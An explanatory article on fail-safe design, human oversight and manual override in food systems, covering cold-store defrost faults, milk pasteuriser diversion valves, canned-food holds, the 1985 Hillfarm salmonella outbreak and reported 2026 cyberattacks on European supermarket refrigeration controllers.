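# Human oversight, fail-safe design and manual override in food and logistics systems

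## Basic ideas of stopping, overriding and supervising machines

Human oversight, fail-safe design and manual override are ways of limiting the harm when an automated system goes wrong. Engineers developed them largely for chemical plants, aircraft and railways. They now matter in food and logistics because software, some of it AI, runs more and more of the equipment used on farms, in cold stores and warehouses, and on lorries and ships.

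One example illustrates most of the basic ideas. At 3 a.m., with nobody in the building, the controller of a cold store starts a routine defrost and fails to end it. A defrost melts ice off the cooling coils by stopping the refrigerant and switching on a heater, so the store is now warming up, and someone or something must intervene to prevent the loss of the food. This is an ordinary fault. The Government of Ontario's *Troubleshooting cold storage problems* lists a defrost that runs too long or does not terminate as something to check when a store is warm.

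A timer might cut off the heater automatically. If it doesn't, a technician might get a call and switch the store to manual control, or a crew might move the pallets to another building. Engineers have separate names for these defences.

### Stopping, overriding and falling back

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safe state | A condition a system can enter and stay in without causing the harm in question | A conveyor belt at rest |
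| Fail-safe | A fault or loss of power puts the system into its safe state without anyone acting | A lorry's spring brakes clamp on when the air pressure drops |
| Fail-operational | The system keeps working after a fault, perhaps at reduced capacity, because stopping would itself do harm | A cold store runs on its second compressor when the first one seizes |
| Manual override | A means by which a person can countermand or replace the automatic control | A hand switch ends a defrost whatever the controller commands |
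| Manual fallback | A way of doing the work without the automated system, with the people, tools and records this needs | Warehouse staff pick orders from printed lists |
| Interlock | A device that physically or logically prevents an action unless set conditions hold | A loading-bay door stays locked until a trailer is in place |

A technician who overrides a runaway defrost protects the food. In process plants, "override" can also mean nearly the opposite. Petro Solutions' *Functional Safety Glossary* groups it with "bypass", "defeat" and "inhibit" as a way of keeping a safety system from doing its job. Overriding the high-temperature cut-out in this sense removes the protection, so "bypass" is the better word for it.

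Whether a machine has an easy safe state depends on what happens after it stops. When a conveyor stops, the boxes stay where they are and a caught sleeve goes no further into the rollers. The belt can stay that way for a week. But heat keeps leaking through the walls of a stopped freezer until the food thaws. Where a conveyor stops also matters, since a belt that halts halfway through an oven leaves its load to burn.

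Whether a stopped machine is safe also depends on the kind of harm considered. IEC 61511-1, a standard for safety systems in process plants (International Electrotechnical Commission [IEC], 2003), defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, including injury that results from damage to property. Preventing the loss of assets is a separate purpose. A freezer that has stopped working does not harm a mechanic inside it, but it is bad for the owner's stock, and it endangers health only if someone later eats the warmed food.

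A stop button suits a conveyor, but a freezer needs some way to keep cooling. For AI that controls physical equipment, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other government agencies, calls for failsafes that return the process to conventional automation or manual control when performance falls below set thresholds. Conventional automation is the better fallback for a freezer overnight, because a simple thermostat works without anyone awake to operate it.

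### Where people stand in the control loop

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, sort automated systems by what a person does while the automation is working:

- With a human *in the loop*, the system cannot carry out a given action until a person approves it.
- With a human *on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene.
- With the human *out of the loop*, it acts without routine human involvement, inside limits that its designers set beforehand.

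They add a fourth role, "in command", for the people who set the goals and limits. For farm robots, they recommend having a human on the loop for routine work and in the loop where a failure may affect safety, the environment or the food supply.

That last recommendation is harder to apply than it looks, because requiring approval guards against wrong actions but does little when a necessary action never happens. A technician who must approve every defrost can refuse one that comes at a bad moment, but when a defrost fails to end, the technician gets no request to act on. If restarting the cooling also needs approval, the store keeps warming until somebody wakes up and gives it. Sharma and Pursiainen recognise both kinds of error, and they leave jobs such as balancing a power grid within milliseconds to machines alone.

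The loop also oversimplifies control by treating it as a single job. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split it into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. In the cold store, a probe reads the air temperature, software compares the reading with those from a normal defrost, a rule selects "end the defrost", and a relay cuts the heater. The owner could automate all four stages, or automate only the first two and have a night technician decide and act.

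Splitting the job up shows how a human check can fail. If the cold store's temperature probe sticks at −18 °C, even a technician with full authority over the decision will see a normal reading and do nothing. *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016) describes a similar failure at Buncefield, an English oil depot. A tank's level sensor failed, so the operator never received the alarm that depended on it. An independent switch that should then have shut off the flow also failed, and the tank overflowed and exploded. CISA wants operators to learn to check an AI system's output against other evidence, such as separate sensors, voltage readings or their own senses. In the cold store, a cheap thermometer on the far wall would be enough if someone read it.

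In 2020, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman criticised talk of "levels" of automation, even with the four stages added. His argument, which appears on the STS Roundtable, is that such talk still makes full automation look like the goal and implies that more automation must bring less human control. A temperature alarm is a fair counterexample to the second point. It automates the measuring and some of the analysis, but gives the technician more control by alerting them to faults they can then correct.

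### Enough time to step in

Authority to intervene is useless if the person arrives too late. The *process safety time* is the time between a failure and the harm it causes if nothing intervenes. The definition in EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, from an association of industrial equipment users, comes with a note that a safety system should respond quickly enough even in the worst case. A person's *response time* is the time needed to notice the failure, decide what to do and do it. A human override protects only if

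$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} < \text{process safety time}.$$

Automatic safeguards must pass the same test. Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* quotes the rule from IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, that the interval between a device's self-tests plus the time it needs to reach a safe state must be less than the process safety time. These times are usually much shorter for a machine than the equivalent times for a human operator.

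Akintoye and Harrow, two process engineers, estimate the right-hand side like this:

$$\text{process safety time} \approx \frac{\text{dangerous value} - \text{alarm setting}}{\text{rate of change}}.$$

They then correct the estimate with a simulation, because real processes rarely change at a constant rate. An industry guideline they cite allows an operator at least 20 to 30 minutes to respond to a safety alarm. They simulated three faults in a distillation column, and each became dangerous well before that, so the alarms could not count as protection. However, their formula measures time from the alarm, while the usual definition measures it from the failure. If the alarm comes late or never comes, the formula leaves out the most important part of the delay.

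Frozen food tolerates interruption better than a distillation column does. *Load Shifting Versus Manual Frequency Reserve* (Gade, Skjøtskift and colleagues, 2023) fits a thermal model to a display freezer in a Danish supermarket, normally kept at −18 °C. Warming the food by one degree takes 6.552 kWh of heat, compared with only 0.077 kWh for the air, so the air warms much faster than the food. At night the thermal resistance between the food and the shop is 5.01 + 61.25, or about 66.3 °C per kilowatt. Suppose the shop is at 20 °C and the owner writes off any food that reaches −15 °C.

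If the compressor stops, heat leaks in at 38 ÷ 66.3 ≈ 0.57 kW. The food warms by 0.57 ÷ 6.552 ≈ 0.09 °C an hour and takes about 35 hours to use up the three-degree margin. By day, when customers keep opening the freezer, it takes nearer 25 hours. If instead the defrost sticks on, with a heater of, say, 2 kW, about 2.4 kW reaches the food, which warms by 0.37 °C an hour and uses up the margin in roughly 8 hours. Process safety time therefore depends on the fault as much as on the equipment.

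Say the defrost sticks at 3 a.m. and there is no alarm. Staff arrive at 6, but this freezer has a scheduled defrost at around 7 and 8, so a warm reading looks normal and nobody worries until 9. It then takes an hour to reach a contractor, and two more for the contractor to arrive and disconnect the heater:

$$6 + 1 + 2 = 9 \text{ hours} > 8 \text{ hours}.$$

The food is lost. If an alarm calls someone at 3.30, only the first term changes, and the sum falls to 3.5 hours. By then the food has warmed by about 1.3 °C. With the heater off, it takes about 14 hours to warm by the remaining 1.7 °C at the daytime rate, which is probably long enough for a proper repair.

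These figures are rough. The model gives all the food a single temperature, although the outermost packets warm first. Gade and colleagues also had no measurements of food temperature with the power off to check the model against. They built it to find out how much a shop could earn by cutting a freezer's power when electricity is expensive. If a controller has let the food warm a little to save money, less of the margin is left when a fault begins.

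In a warehouse, the time to act can matter more than anything else. ACR Journal (2019), a refrigeration trade magazine, describes an emergency cooling unit in a 20-foot container as a rapid response because crews can install it within hours of its arrival, but delivery takes additional time. Chilled goods allow less time for this than frozen goods. *Power cuts*, an advice page from Gloucestershire County Council in England, gives about four hours for a refrigerator without power and up to 24 for a freezer with its doors shut.

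### Whether anyone can undo the damage

Missing the deadline matters less if somebody can fix the result afterwards. *Reversibility* is how far, how fast and at what cost people can undo the effects of an action. If a warehouse system sends a pallet to the wrong aisle, a forklift driver can correct the mistake in one trip, but nobody can undo the damage if a controller lets the frozen goods on it thaw.

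Cooling food again after it has warmed does not restore the shelf life it has lost. Fresh food stays fit to eat for a limited time after harvest, and cold storage extends that time by slowing the growth of microbes, as *Determining Optimal Lot Size, Reorder Point, and Quality Features* (2024) explains. The council's advice reflects this by allowing chilled food only one period out of refrigeration, of up to four hours, so a second power cut does not start a new allowance.

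A person can still prevent harm after the deadline for saving the food has passed. Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* distinguishes a hazardous event, which can cause harm, from a harmful event, which has caused it. Food spoiling in a locked store is a hazardous event, and it becomes a harmful one only when somebody eats the food. Until then, a manager who knows which pallets got warm can throw them away, so the owner loses the stock but the customers stay well. A temperature record that survives the controller's failure is therefore useful even when it comes too late to save the food.

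Just-in-time delivery, in which goods arrive shortly before a shop or factory needs them, makes both tests harder even when nothing spoils. Because there is little spare stock, the process safety time of a stoppage shrinks to the hours that the stock on the shelf lasts. Sending a delayed lorry later does not recover the morning's lost sales, and fresh food keeps ageing while it waits. Larger stocks would allow more time, but extra fresh food may spoil.

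### Three positions on human control

One position is that people should stay in control. The FAA's *Automation*, a 2003 chapter of design rules from the US aviation regulator, forbids automation that removes the user from command, because the user carries the responsibility and automation can fail. It lets automation veto a user without an override only when the user has too little time to decide, which is a version of the time test. The EU AI Act's duty of human oversight also tends to favor human control.

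Engineers in process plants often prefer to automate the safeguard by installing a safety system that is independent of the ordinary controls. The last part of this system, which the IEC calls the final element, is the valve or switch that physically puts the plant into a safe state. The system can act faster than any operator could, as in Akintoye and Harrow's distillation column, but it covers only the dangers its designers foresaw. It can also fail, as at Buncefield, where the independent switch failed along with the alarm.

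The remaining position is to give machines the routine work and keep people available to handle what nobody foresaw. Ellerstrand (2024), in the aviation safety magazine *HindSight*, argues that even very well-designed systems have flaws, and that these systems perform well because people make up for the flaws. But it is difficult to keep people prepared for this role. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. People are also poor at monitoring a machine that almost always works.

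## The milk pasteuriser that diverts unsafe milk by itself

Pasteurisation heats milk enough to kill the disease organisms in it. A continuous pasteuriser does this while the milk flows through a pipe, usually at about 72 °C for 15 seconds. If the milk comes out too cold, a *flow-diversion valve* automatically sends it back before it can reach the bottling side, so the plant does not rely on someone watching a thermometer.

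The American rules for this valve are in the *Grade "A" Pasteurized Milk Ordinance* (2023), a model code from the US Food and Drug Administration. All fifty states take part in the programme built on it, and state agencies do most of the enforcement. States are now moving to a 2025 revision. In its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the Oregon Department of Agriculture expects no substantially burdensome new requirements from the revision. The Idaho State Department of Agriculture's *2025 PMO Changes* mentions no change to the flow-diversion valve, though it describes many revisions only as clarifications. The 2023 rules on the valve therefore probably still hold.

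### The path of the milk

Raw milk flows from a supply tank through a *regenerator*, a set of thin steel plates with hot pasteurised milk on the other side. This warms the raw milk cheaply. A timing pump then pushes it through the heater, where hot water or steam brings it to pasteurisation temperature, and into the holding tube.

The holding tube is a plain pipe. Its length and the speed of the pump set the heating time, and even the fastest particle of milk must spend the full 15 seconds inside. The FDA requires plants to install the tube so that nobody can shorten the time by leaving out a section. If the pump has a belt drive, it must be designed so that a worn belt slows the pump, which heats the milk for longer.

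At the end of the tube, the milk passes a thermometer for people to read and a sensor that drives the controller. In Justia's *Alabama Administrative Code*, a state version of the same rules, the valve opens the forward path at 72 °C (161 °F). Hot milk flows to the regenerator, where it warms the incoming raw milk, and then cools to 4.5 °C or below. Colder milk returns through a diversion line to the supply tank to be heated again.

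The sensor can be no more than 46 cm upstream of the valve. Suppose the holding tube is 15 metres long. Milk that takes 15 seconds to pass through it moves at one metre per second, so it covers the last stretch in

$$\frac{0.46\ \text{m}}{1\ \text{m/s}} \approx 0.5\ \text{seconds}.$$

No operator could read a thermometer and turn a valve in that time. Even the automatic system may be too slow if the temperature drops suddenly. The rules let a safety computer take up to a second between checks of its inputs, and let the pump run for up to another second while the valve moves. To keep any underheated milk from getting through, a dairy should therefore set the valve to divert slightly above the legal minimum temperature, so that it starts moving while the milk is still hot enough.

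### Why a spring moves the valve

Rodem's *762 Flo Diversion Valve Manual* (2021) describes how compressed air pushes a piston one way and a spring pushes it back when the air pressure is lost. In a pasteuriser, the air holds the forward path open and the spring returns the valve to the divert position. The air usually comes through a solenoid, a small electric valve that admits air only while the controller supplies current.

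The valve sends milk forward only when the milk is hot and the valve has both electricity and compressed air. If any of these conditions fails, a spring diverts the milk. If the spring instead held the forward path open and compressed air diverted the milk, the valve would work just as well in normal operation, but a burst air hose would send raw milk towards the bottles.

Springs can break and valves can jam, so the FDA requires further defences:

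| Fault | Response |
|---|---|
| The milk at the sensor is too cold | The controller cuts the current, the air escapes and the spring diverts the milk |
| The electricity fails | The solenoid releases the air, the spring diverts the milk and the pumps stop |
| The compressed air fails | The spring diverts the milk, even if it is hot |
| The valve fails to divert fully while the milk is cold | A position switch detects this and an interlock stops the pumps |
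| The valve leaks while diverting | The leak runs out through an opening on the forward side before it can join the pasteurised milk |

Some of the rules guard against simpler faults. It must be impossible to tighten the packing nut around the valve stem so far that the valve cannot divert fully. The diversion line must not contain a valve that could block it.

When the pump stops, the milk near the sensor stays hot for the first few minutes, so the diversion valve stays in the forward position and milk may flow backwards through it. That could lower the pressure on the pasteurised side of the regenerator, and if a plate had cracked, raw milk might then leak into the pasteurised milk. To prevent this, the Ordinance requires the pasteurised milk to rise, after the regenerator, at least 30.5 cm above the highest raw milk and be open to the air there. Gravity then keeps the pasteurised side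 at the higher pressure, so any leak runs from the pasteurised milk into the raw.

### Who can overrule the valve

An operator can choose between three modes: product (also called process), inspect, and clean-in-place. In product mode, the controller determines where the milk goes. In inspect mode, which is for checking the valve, any pump that injects flavourings or other ingredients must stop or be shut off from the line. Clean-in-place mode runs cleaning fluid through the equipment, so the valve has to open whatever the temperature.

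Someone could misuse the cleaning mode to send cold milk forward, so the FDA requires the valve to divert for at least ten minutes after the operator selects that mode. In ordinary 15-second systems, the booster pump, which helps feed raw milk through the regenerator, must also stay off during that time. The cleaning programme can then run the pumps and move the valve freely, so the rule delays misuse but does not prevent it.

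The operator can stop the pumps at any time, but can start them with the manual switches only when the milk is hot enough or the valve is fully diverted. Inspectors also divert the milk by hand as part of their checks. The safety computer's terminals must have no override switches that someone could reach without breaking an official seal.

This is a *one-directional override*, which lets anyone at the controls stop the product but lets nobody push doubtful product forward. It works only one way because diverting good milk wastes some heat and a few minutes of production, while sending bad milk forward can make thousands of people ill. An operator who is behind schedule also has a motive to believe that the sensor is wrong. Sometimes it will be wrong, and the plant will lose a little production unnecessarily, but that loss is acceptable given the risk of illness.

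The daily checks reflect the same preference. The operator compares the controller's temperature reading with the separate thermometer and must adjust the controller to read no higher than the thermometer. Any remaining difference makes the plant divert more milk than it needs to.

State inspectors test the equipment and then seal the temperature setting, the pump's speed control and access to the computer's program. They test the holding time at installation, every six months, after any alteration that might affect it, and whenever someone has broken the seal on the speed control. A pasteuriser that fails a required test cannot run until the plant has fixed the cause. Some plants with an approved hazard-control programme may use their own qualified staff for the tests, which makes the tests less independent.

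Anyone with pliers can break a seal, but the broken seal shows that someone has tampered. The temperature chart has a similar purpose. One pen records when the valve is sending milk forward and when it is diverting it, and a pin pierces the paper so that nobody can turn the chart to fake the record.

### Keeping the safety computer separate

Many pasteurisers now use a computer in place of hard-wired relays. The FDA sees two new dangers in this. A computer works through its tasks in sequence, so other work can distract it from the valve, and a few keystrokes can change its whole logic. The Ordinance therefore sets strict limits on what the FDA calls the "public health computer":

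- Each pasteuriser has its own safety computer, with no other part in the routine running of the plant.
- No other computer or operator screen can command it, address it or put it on standby.
- Other computers can request an action, such as starting a pump, and the safety computer grants or refuses the request according to its own rules.
- It can report its status to other computers, but only through a separate output wired to an input on the other machine.
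- It checks every input and updates every output at least once a second, and its program contains no instructions that jump out of that sequence.
- If it loses power or goes into standby, all its controls move to their fail-safe positions.

Inspectors can test this separation by trying to start the booster pump through the computer that runs the cleaning cycle while the pasteuriser is in product mode. If this or a similar attempt compromises a safety control, someone has to reprogram or alter the system before the inspectors seal it.

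An intruder who took over the plant's main computer could therefore request that cold milk go forward, but could not force it. This protection matters wherever attackers can reach a controller, as they did in supermarket refrigeration in 2026. It depends on the safety program being simple. The FDA holds that the program can and must be free of errors because it is short, a claim that would be hard to make about the software that runs a whole dairy.

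### Holding a batch of canned food

Canned food needs a different procedure, because the canner may discover a fault only after the cans have left the cooker. The canner heats them according to a "scheduled process", which sets the time, temperature and other conditions needed to make the food safe. LegalFix's *Deviations in processing, venting, or control of critical factors* gives the US rule for low-acid canned food, 21 CFR 113.89. If a batch gets less than its scheduled process, the company must either fully process it again or set it aside for a competent expert to evaluate.

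Under the FDA's *Guide to Inspections of Low Acid Canned Food 13*, the company must reprocess or destroy the food unless the evaluation shows that it is free of organisms that could threaten public health. Nothing can leave the plant until the company has documents clearing it. According to the FDA's *Guide to Inspections of Low Acid Canned Food 11*, the company must notify the FDA if some of an unsafe batch has already gone out. The rule about who decides is stricter for canned meat. According to *Process Deviations* (2021), from the Agriculture Department's food inspection service (FSIS), a company cannot ship meat held for evaluation until the service's staff have reviewed the evidence and approved the company's plan for it.

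In canning, a person can send doubtful food forward, which no one may do with milk. But that person is a specialist who works from records, away from the production line, and the food stays in the plant unless the evidence shows it is safe. Cans keep for months, so holding them costs little and the decision can wait. Half-heated milk in a pipe cannot wait for a specialist, and sending it through the heater again costs less than consulting one.

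### The Hillfarm outbreak

A flow-diversion valve protects milk only at the point in the pipe where it is installed. In 1985, milk from Hillfarm Dairy in Melrose Park, Illinois, caused one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in American history, even though it had gone through a pasteuriser.

*Milk-Borne Salmonellosis* (US Centers for Disease Control, 1985) reported more than 1,500 confirmed cases in northern Illinois between 22 March and 8 April. The dairy stopped production on 9 April. *Massive outbreak of antimicrobial-resistant salmonellosis traced to pasteurized milk* (Ryan, Nickels and colleagues, 1987) gave a final count of over 16,000 confirmed infections, in two waves, from two brands of milk. A case is confirmed only when a laboratory grows the bacterium from a patient's sample, so these figures leave out people who were ill but never tested. The Conversation's *Contaminated milk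 from one plant in Illinois sickened thousands with Salmonella* puts the true number of infections in the hundreds of thousands, with at least 12 deaths.

Pasteurisation kills salmonella, so the CDC thought that either the plant had underheated the milk or something had contaminated it afterwards. The Los Angeles Times' *Faulty Valve Linked to Cases of Salmonella* reports that a team of experts later settled on contamination, most likely caused by a faulty pipe valve. The valve had apparently let raw milk mix with pasteurised milk, and had been malfunctioning for almost a year. Jeremy Margolis, the state's inspector general, said that "this wasn't a failure of the pasteurization process".

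The order of work at Hillfarm probably made this more dangerous. Dairies separate cream from skimmed milk, then blend them again to get the fat content they want. According to Food Manufacturing's *40 Years Later, Revisiting the Worst Salmonella Outbreak in U.S. History*, most dairies pasteurise after blending, but Hillfarm pasteurised before it. Any bacteria that got in during blending would therefore not have been heated.

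If the experts were right, the heater, holding tube and diversion valve could have passed every test while raw milk leaked in elsewhere. The temperature chart would have looked normal because its sensor measures the milk at the end of the holding tube. Nobody would have needed to override the controls, because the bypass was in the pipework. To find such a bypass, an inspector has to trace every route by which raw milk could reach the finished product, including routes that are supposed to be shut.

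The current Ordinance covers many of these routes. It forbids plants from adjusting pasteurised milk with unpasteurised milk unless they pasteurise the mixture again. In some layouts, it also requires a "block-and-bleed" valve on the cream line, which closes the line and opens a drain so that a leak drains out instead of crossing over.

### Where the design stops working

The pasteuriser works so well partly because one temperature reading is nearly enough to show whether the milk is safe. The pump and the tube fix the heating time, and decades of evidence connect time and temperature to the death of the organisms. But the sensor does not detect what is in the pipe. Products with at least 10% fat, or with added sweeteners, need another 3 °C, so a setting that is right for plain milk is too low for cream. Heat also does not destroy the toxins that some staphylococci produce in poorly chilled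 milk. The FDA warns that these toxins can cause severe illness, and milk containing them would still pass the valve at 72 °C.

Diverting the milk causes little loss at first, but if the heater stays broken, the raw-milk tanks fill up while the farms keep sending more. Someone must then find another plant to take the milk or throw it away.

Milk is also unusually easy to reprocess, though the Ordinance limits this. A plant can repasteurise milk drained from the equipment at the end of a run only if it handles the milk hygienically and keeps it at 7 °C or below, and it must discard any milk that has leaked or spilled. Many foods can't be reprocessed. A bakery can't repair a burnt loaf, and a producer can't pasteurise contaminated lettuce and still sell it as salad. A freezer also has no divert position for a spring to return to.

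## The 2026 attacks on supermarket refrigeration

On the night of Sunday 11 October 2026, attackers sent commands to refrigeration controllers in hundreds of French supermarkets and made the fridges and freezers defrost continuously. Three weeks later the same thing happened in other European countries. Freezers routinely defrost themselves, so the attackers could cause damage just by keeping the defrosting from ending.

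### The two nights

French retailers first reported refrigeration problems at 300 or more Intermarché and Netto stores, fewer than 100 Coopérative U stores, about 30 Monoprix stores and several E.Leclerc stores, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Une cyberattaque perturbe les installations frigorifiques de centaines de supermarchés*. *Danfoss moves to mitigate cyberattack* (Everitt, 2026) put the total at around 500 on the Monday evening.

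The later official figure of about 700 comes from *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI*, a 9 November 2026 report by CERT-FR, the French government's computer emergency team. The victims also included small butchers, a slaughterhouse and cooperative food factories.

In at least 15 cases, CERT-FR found, the attack started a fire, which threatened anyone in the building as well as the stock.

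Some stores threw away all their perishable goods, according to Al-Monitor's *France says Iran behind 'unprecedented' cyberattacks on fridges* (2026). Everitt put the food losses in the millions of euros. Lazzaroni's *Danfoss au cœur de la cyberattaque qui fait chauffer les frigos* (2026) reports losses of tens of thousands of euros at one store in the Alsatian town of Haguenau and more than €200,000 at another.

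The second wave began around midnight on Sunday 1 November. The counts below come from ABC News' *Freezers at supermarkets in several European countries hit by apparent cyberattacks* (2026) and, for Ireland, from Coker's *Cyber-Attack on Refrigeration Systems Hits Supermarkets Across Europe* (2026).

| Country | Stores affected | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium and Luxembourg | Several dozen Delhaize stores, and 15 of Carrefour's more than 700 in Belgium | Fewer fresh and frozen products on sale at Delhaize |
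| Sweden | Six Coop stores and "a limited number" of ICA stores | One ICA store found its freezers set to 50 °C and threw the food away |
| Ireland | 13 SuperValu stores | The chain removed chilled and frozen food as a precaution |
| Estonia | One customer of the equipment maker Kitman Coldtech | No significant damage |

The attacks eventually reached at least 11 countries. *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* (Martin, 2026) lists British meat suppliers and three sites of the French blood service among the victims. *European countries hit by supermarket freezer cyberattacks* (Cole, 2026) again puts the value of the ruined food in the millions of euros.

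France has blamed the October attack on Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. *France Blames Iran for Supermarket Fridge Hack* (Poireault, 2026) reports that investigators found internet addresses linked to Iran, Farsi words in the traces and methods that matched the unit's earlier campaigns. Iran's foreign ministry called the accusation malicious and baseless, according to Xinhua's *L'Iran rejette les accusations françaises d'implication dans une cyberattaque* (2026). The French findings do not cover the November wave, so it is unclear whether the same group was behind it.

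There had been some warning. CERT-FR notes that Shahid Kaveh had already claimed attacks on Israeli refrigeration equipment in March and April 2026.

### What normally ends a defrost

A freezer's cooling coil is colder than the air around it, so moisture freezes onto it. As the frost builds up, it insulates the coil and blocks the airflow, so the freezer cools less well. The controller therefore melts the frost at set times with an electric heater or hot refrigerant gas. Many chilled cabinets need no heater because the air inside them is above freezing and melts the frost.

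The defrost normally ends when a sensor on the coil reaches a set temperature, perhaps 10 °C. Melting ice holds the coil near 0 °C, so a warmer reading means the ice has gone. If the sensor never reaches the set temperature, a timer ends the defrost after, say, 45 minutes. The controller then lets the coil drip, restarts the refrigerant and turns the fans on last, so they don't blow warm, wet air over the food.

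Both limits are usually numbers stored in the controller's memory. CERT-FR found that the attackers had set the defrost settings to high temperatures. If a coil must reach 50 °C before the heater turns off, it may take hours to get there or never do so. The timer should still have ended the cycle, but Everitt describes a continuous defrost, so the attackers probably changed the timer as well or kept starting new cycles.

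This also makes some of the temperatures in the news doubtful. Le Monde Informatique reported that some equipment had climbed to 50 °C, but Lazzaroni gives 50 °C as a defrost setting. Poireault (2026), in *French Supermarket Cyber-Attack Impacts More Refrigeration Controllers*, cites a *Le Monde* report that attackers near Bordeaux changed a freezer's setting from −22 °C to 150 °C. The food surely never got near 150 °C, but a heater stays on if it cannot reach its set temperature.

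Amir Preminger, chief technology officer of the industrial security company Claroty, told Poireault that a mistyped parameter could not cause such a defrost, because someone has to start it. He did not think the attack was sophisticated, but it did require someone who knew which command would spoil the food.

### A limit outside the controller

A *thermal cut-out* can stop the heater whatever the controller's settings. The common type is a small disc of two bonded metals, mounted near the coil and wired in series with the heater. The metals expand by different amounts, so at a fixed temperature, say 25 °C, the disc snaps into another shape and breaks the circuit. It has no software or network connection, so someone has to go to the freezer and replace it to change its limit.

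A working cut-out on each heater would probably have prevented most of the fires. It would also have given staff more time, though it would not have restarted the cooling. In the earlier example of the Danish display freezer, a defrost forced at midnight would ruin the food by about 8 a.m., but with the heater off the food would last through all of Monday.

That estimate assumes the heater stays off. Some cut-outs close again once they cool, so the heater keeps coming back on and some heat still reaches the food. Cut-outs that stay open until a person resets them protect the food better in an attack, but if one trips needlessly, the freezer stops defrosting and its coil slowly ices up until somebody notices.

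A heater cut-out does little for chilled food, which lasts only about four hours without cooling. Chilled food needs a separate thermostat that measures the air in the cabinet and, above a set limit, takes over the refrigerant valve and restarts the cooling. This thermostat should be able to start cooling but never block it. If a fault makes it run the cooling too much, the store gets an iced-up coil or some frozen lettuce, either of which costs less than a cabinet of spoiled meat.

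It is unclear how many of the affected stores had either device. The 15 fires suggest that some had no working heater cut-out, though a fire could also have started in old wiring that was never meant to carry the heater's current for hours. Another hint comes from Stephan Moelans, who runs the Belgian refrigeration company Sabcobel. He said in *Second wave of refrigeration cyberattacks hits European supermarkets* (Zorz, 2026) that a thorough fix needs physical changes to the units as well as new software. The article does not specify the changes, but they could include an independent limit.

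### How technicians took back control

Response times varied widely. In Estonia, Kitman Coldtech's chief executive said that the response came within minutes, and the store lost almost nothing. In Belgium, Sabcobel's technicians worked all night and into the morning disconnecting units from the network. The French stores' response times are unclear. Many were still short of stock two days later, but that delay includes restocking as well as repairs.

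The technicians had good reason to disconnect the units from the network first. One who watched the attack near Bordeaux saw several settings change every second, which suggests that a program was making the changes. A person re-entering the correct values at the controller's own screen could not have kept up, so the manual override was of little use while the network cable was plugged in.

Unplugging the cable probably doesn't end the defrost either, because a controller normally keeps its last settings. Someone must restore the correct settings, one cabinet at a time if there is no saved copy. A hand switch that directly cuts the heater and opens the refrigerant valve would be faster, and a shop worker could use it before the technician arrived.

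### Why the fridges were online

European rules require stores to keep timestamped temperature records and to have an alarm for abnormal warming, according to Poireault, and stores generally connect their fridges to the internet to comply. The connection also lets an engineer diagnose a fault remotely. This oversight can save the food in a cold store when a defrost gets stuck overnight.

The connection used for temperature records and alarms also carried the harmful commands. Records and alarms only require data to leave the building, so the connection did not need to accept commands for them. The safety computer in an American dairy can report its status to other machines without accepting commands from them, and a fridge could do the same. Remote repair, however, does require incoming commands.

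Responsibility for these connections was also unclear. Doriane explains in *Frigo d'importance vitale* (2026) that the contractors who install and maintain the controllers often administer them too, outside the retailer's usual computer security. Direct access through a web page suits refrigeration engineers, who would otherwise have to ask the client's IT department to arrange a connection. The store's technical staff, the contractor and the IT department each look after part of the system, and all of them can miss a danger in the connection between the parts.

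### Multiplying the layers of protection

Engineers in process plants use *layers-of-protection analysis* to estimate how much protection a set of defences provides. They multiply the frequency of a dangerous fault by the chance that each layer fails when needed.

Suppose that a store's controller sticks in defrost once in 10 years. A cut-out that ends the defrost and restarts the cooling fails 1 time in 100. An alarm calls a technician, who arrives too late 1 time in 10. The expected rate of losses is

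$$0.1 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.0001 \text{ a year},$$

or one loss in 10,000 years. The inputs are only illustrative, but the method shows how much depends on keeping the layers separate. Strictly, the second number is the chance that the cut-out fails *given that* the controller has already failed, and the third is the chance that the alarm response fails given both. If the "cut-out" is a line in the controller's program and the alarm passes through the controller too, both chances rise to 1.

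| Arrangement | Calculation | One loss in |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cut-out and separate alarm | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 10,000 years |
| Separate cut-out, alarm through the controller | 0.1 × 0.01 × 1 | 1,000 years |
| Cut-out and alarm both in the controller | 0.1 × 1 × 1 | 10 years |

In the store in the bottom row, a single fault can disable the temperature limit, the timer and the alarm, because all three are part of the same controller. The store may therefore look better protected than it is.

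The figure of 1 in 100 for the cut-out also depends on testing. The controller normally ends the defrost long before the cut-out has to act, so a broken cut-out can go unnoticed for years. For a part that fails at random, the average chance of finding it broken is roughly

$$\frac{\text{failure rate} \times \text{time between tests}}{2}.$$

A cut-out that fails on average once in 50 years and is tested every year has a 1 in 100 chance (0.02 × 1 ÷ 2) of not working when it is needed. If it is tested only every ten years, the chance is 1 in 10.

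### Why an attack breaks the calculation

All these numbers are for chance faults. If 700 stores each had separate layers and lost their stock once in 10,000 years, one of them would lose its stock about every 14 years, but in October the attackers hit about 700 sites in one night.

Attackers look for the layers they can reach over the network and disable them together. How often a software limit fails by accident is then irrelevant, because the attacker changes it on purpose. Attackers also choose the time, and both waves began late on a Sunday night, when few stores have anyone in the building.

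Attacking many stores at once also weakens the human response. The 1 in 10 chance of a late technician is based on a technician with only one call to answer. If a contractor looks after forty stores and all forty alarms go off at midnight, most calls will go unanswered for hours. This may partly explain why the Estonian company, with one customer under attack, could respond in minutes while the Belgian technicians needed all night.

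A hard-wired cut-out remains useful during an attack because the attacker can't reach it. If all 700 stores had one that also restarted the cooling, and each cut-out failed 1 time in 100, an attack would ruin the stock of about seven stores on average. The number could be higher if a manufacturer had set a whole batch wrongly, or if contractors had bridged the cut-outs to stop nuisance trips.

### Patching, disconnecting and hard-wiring

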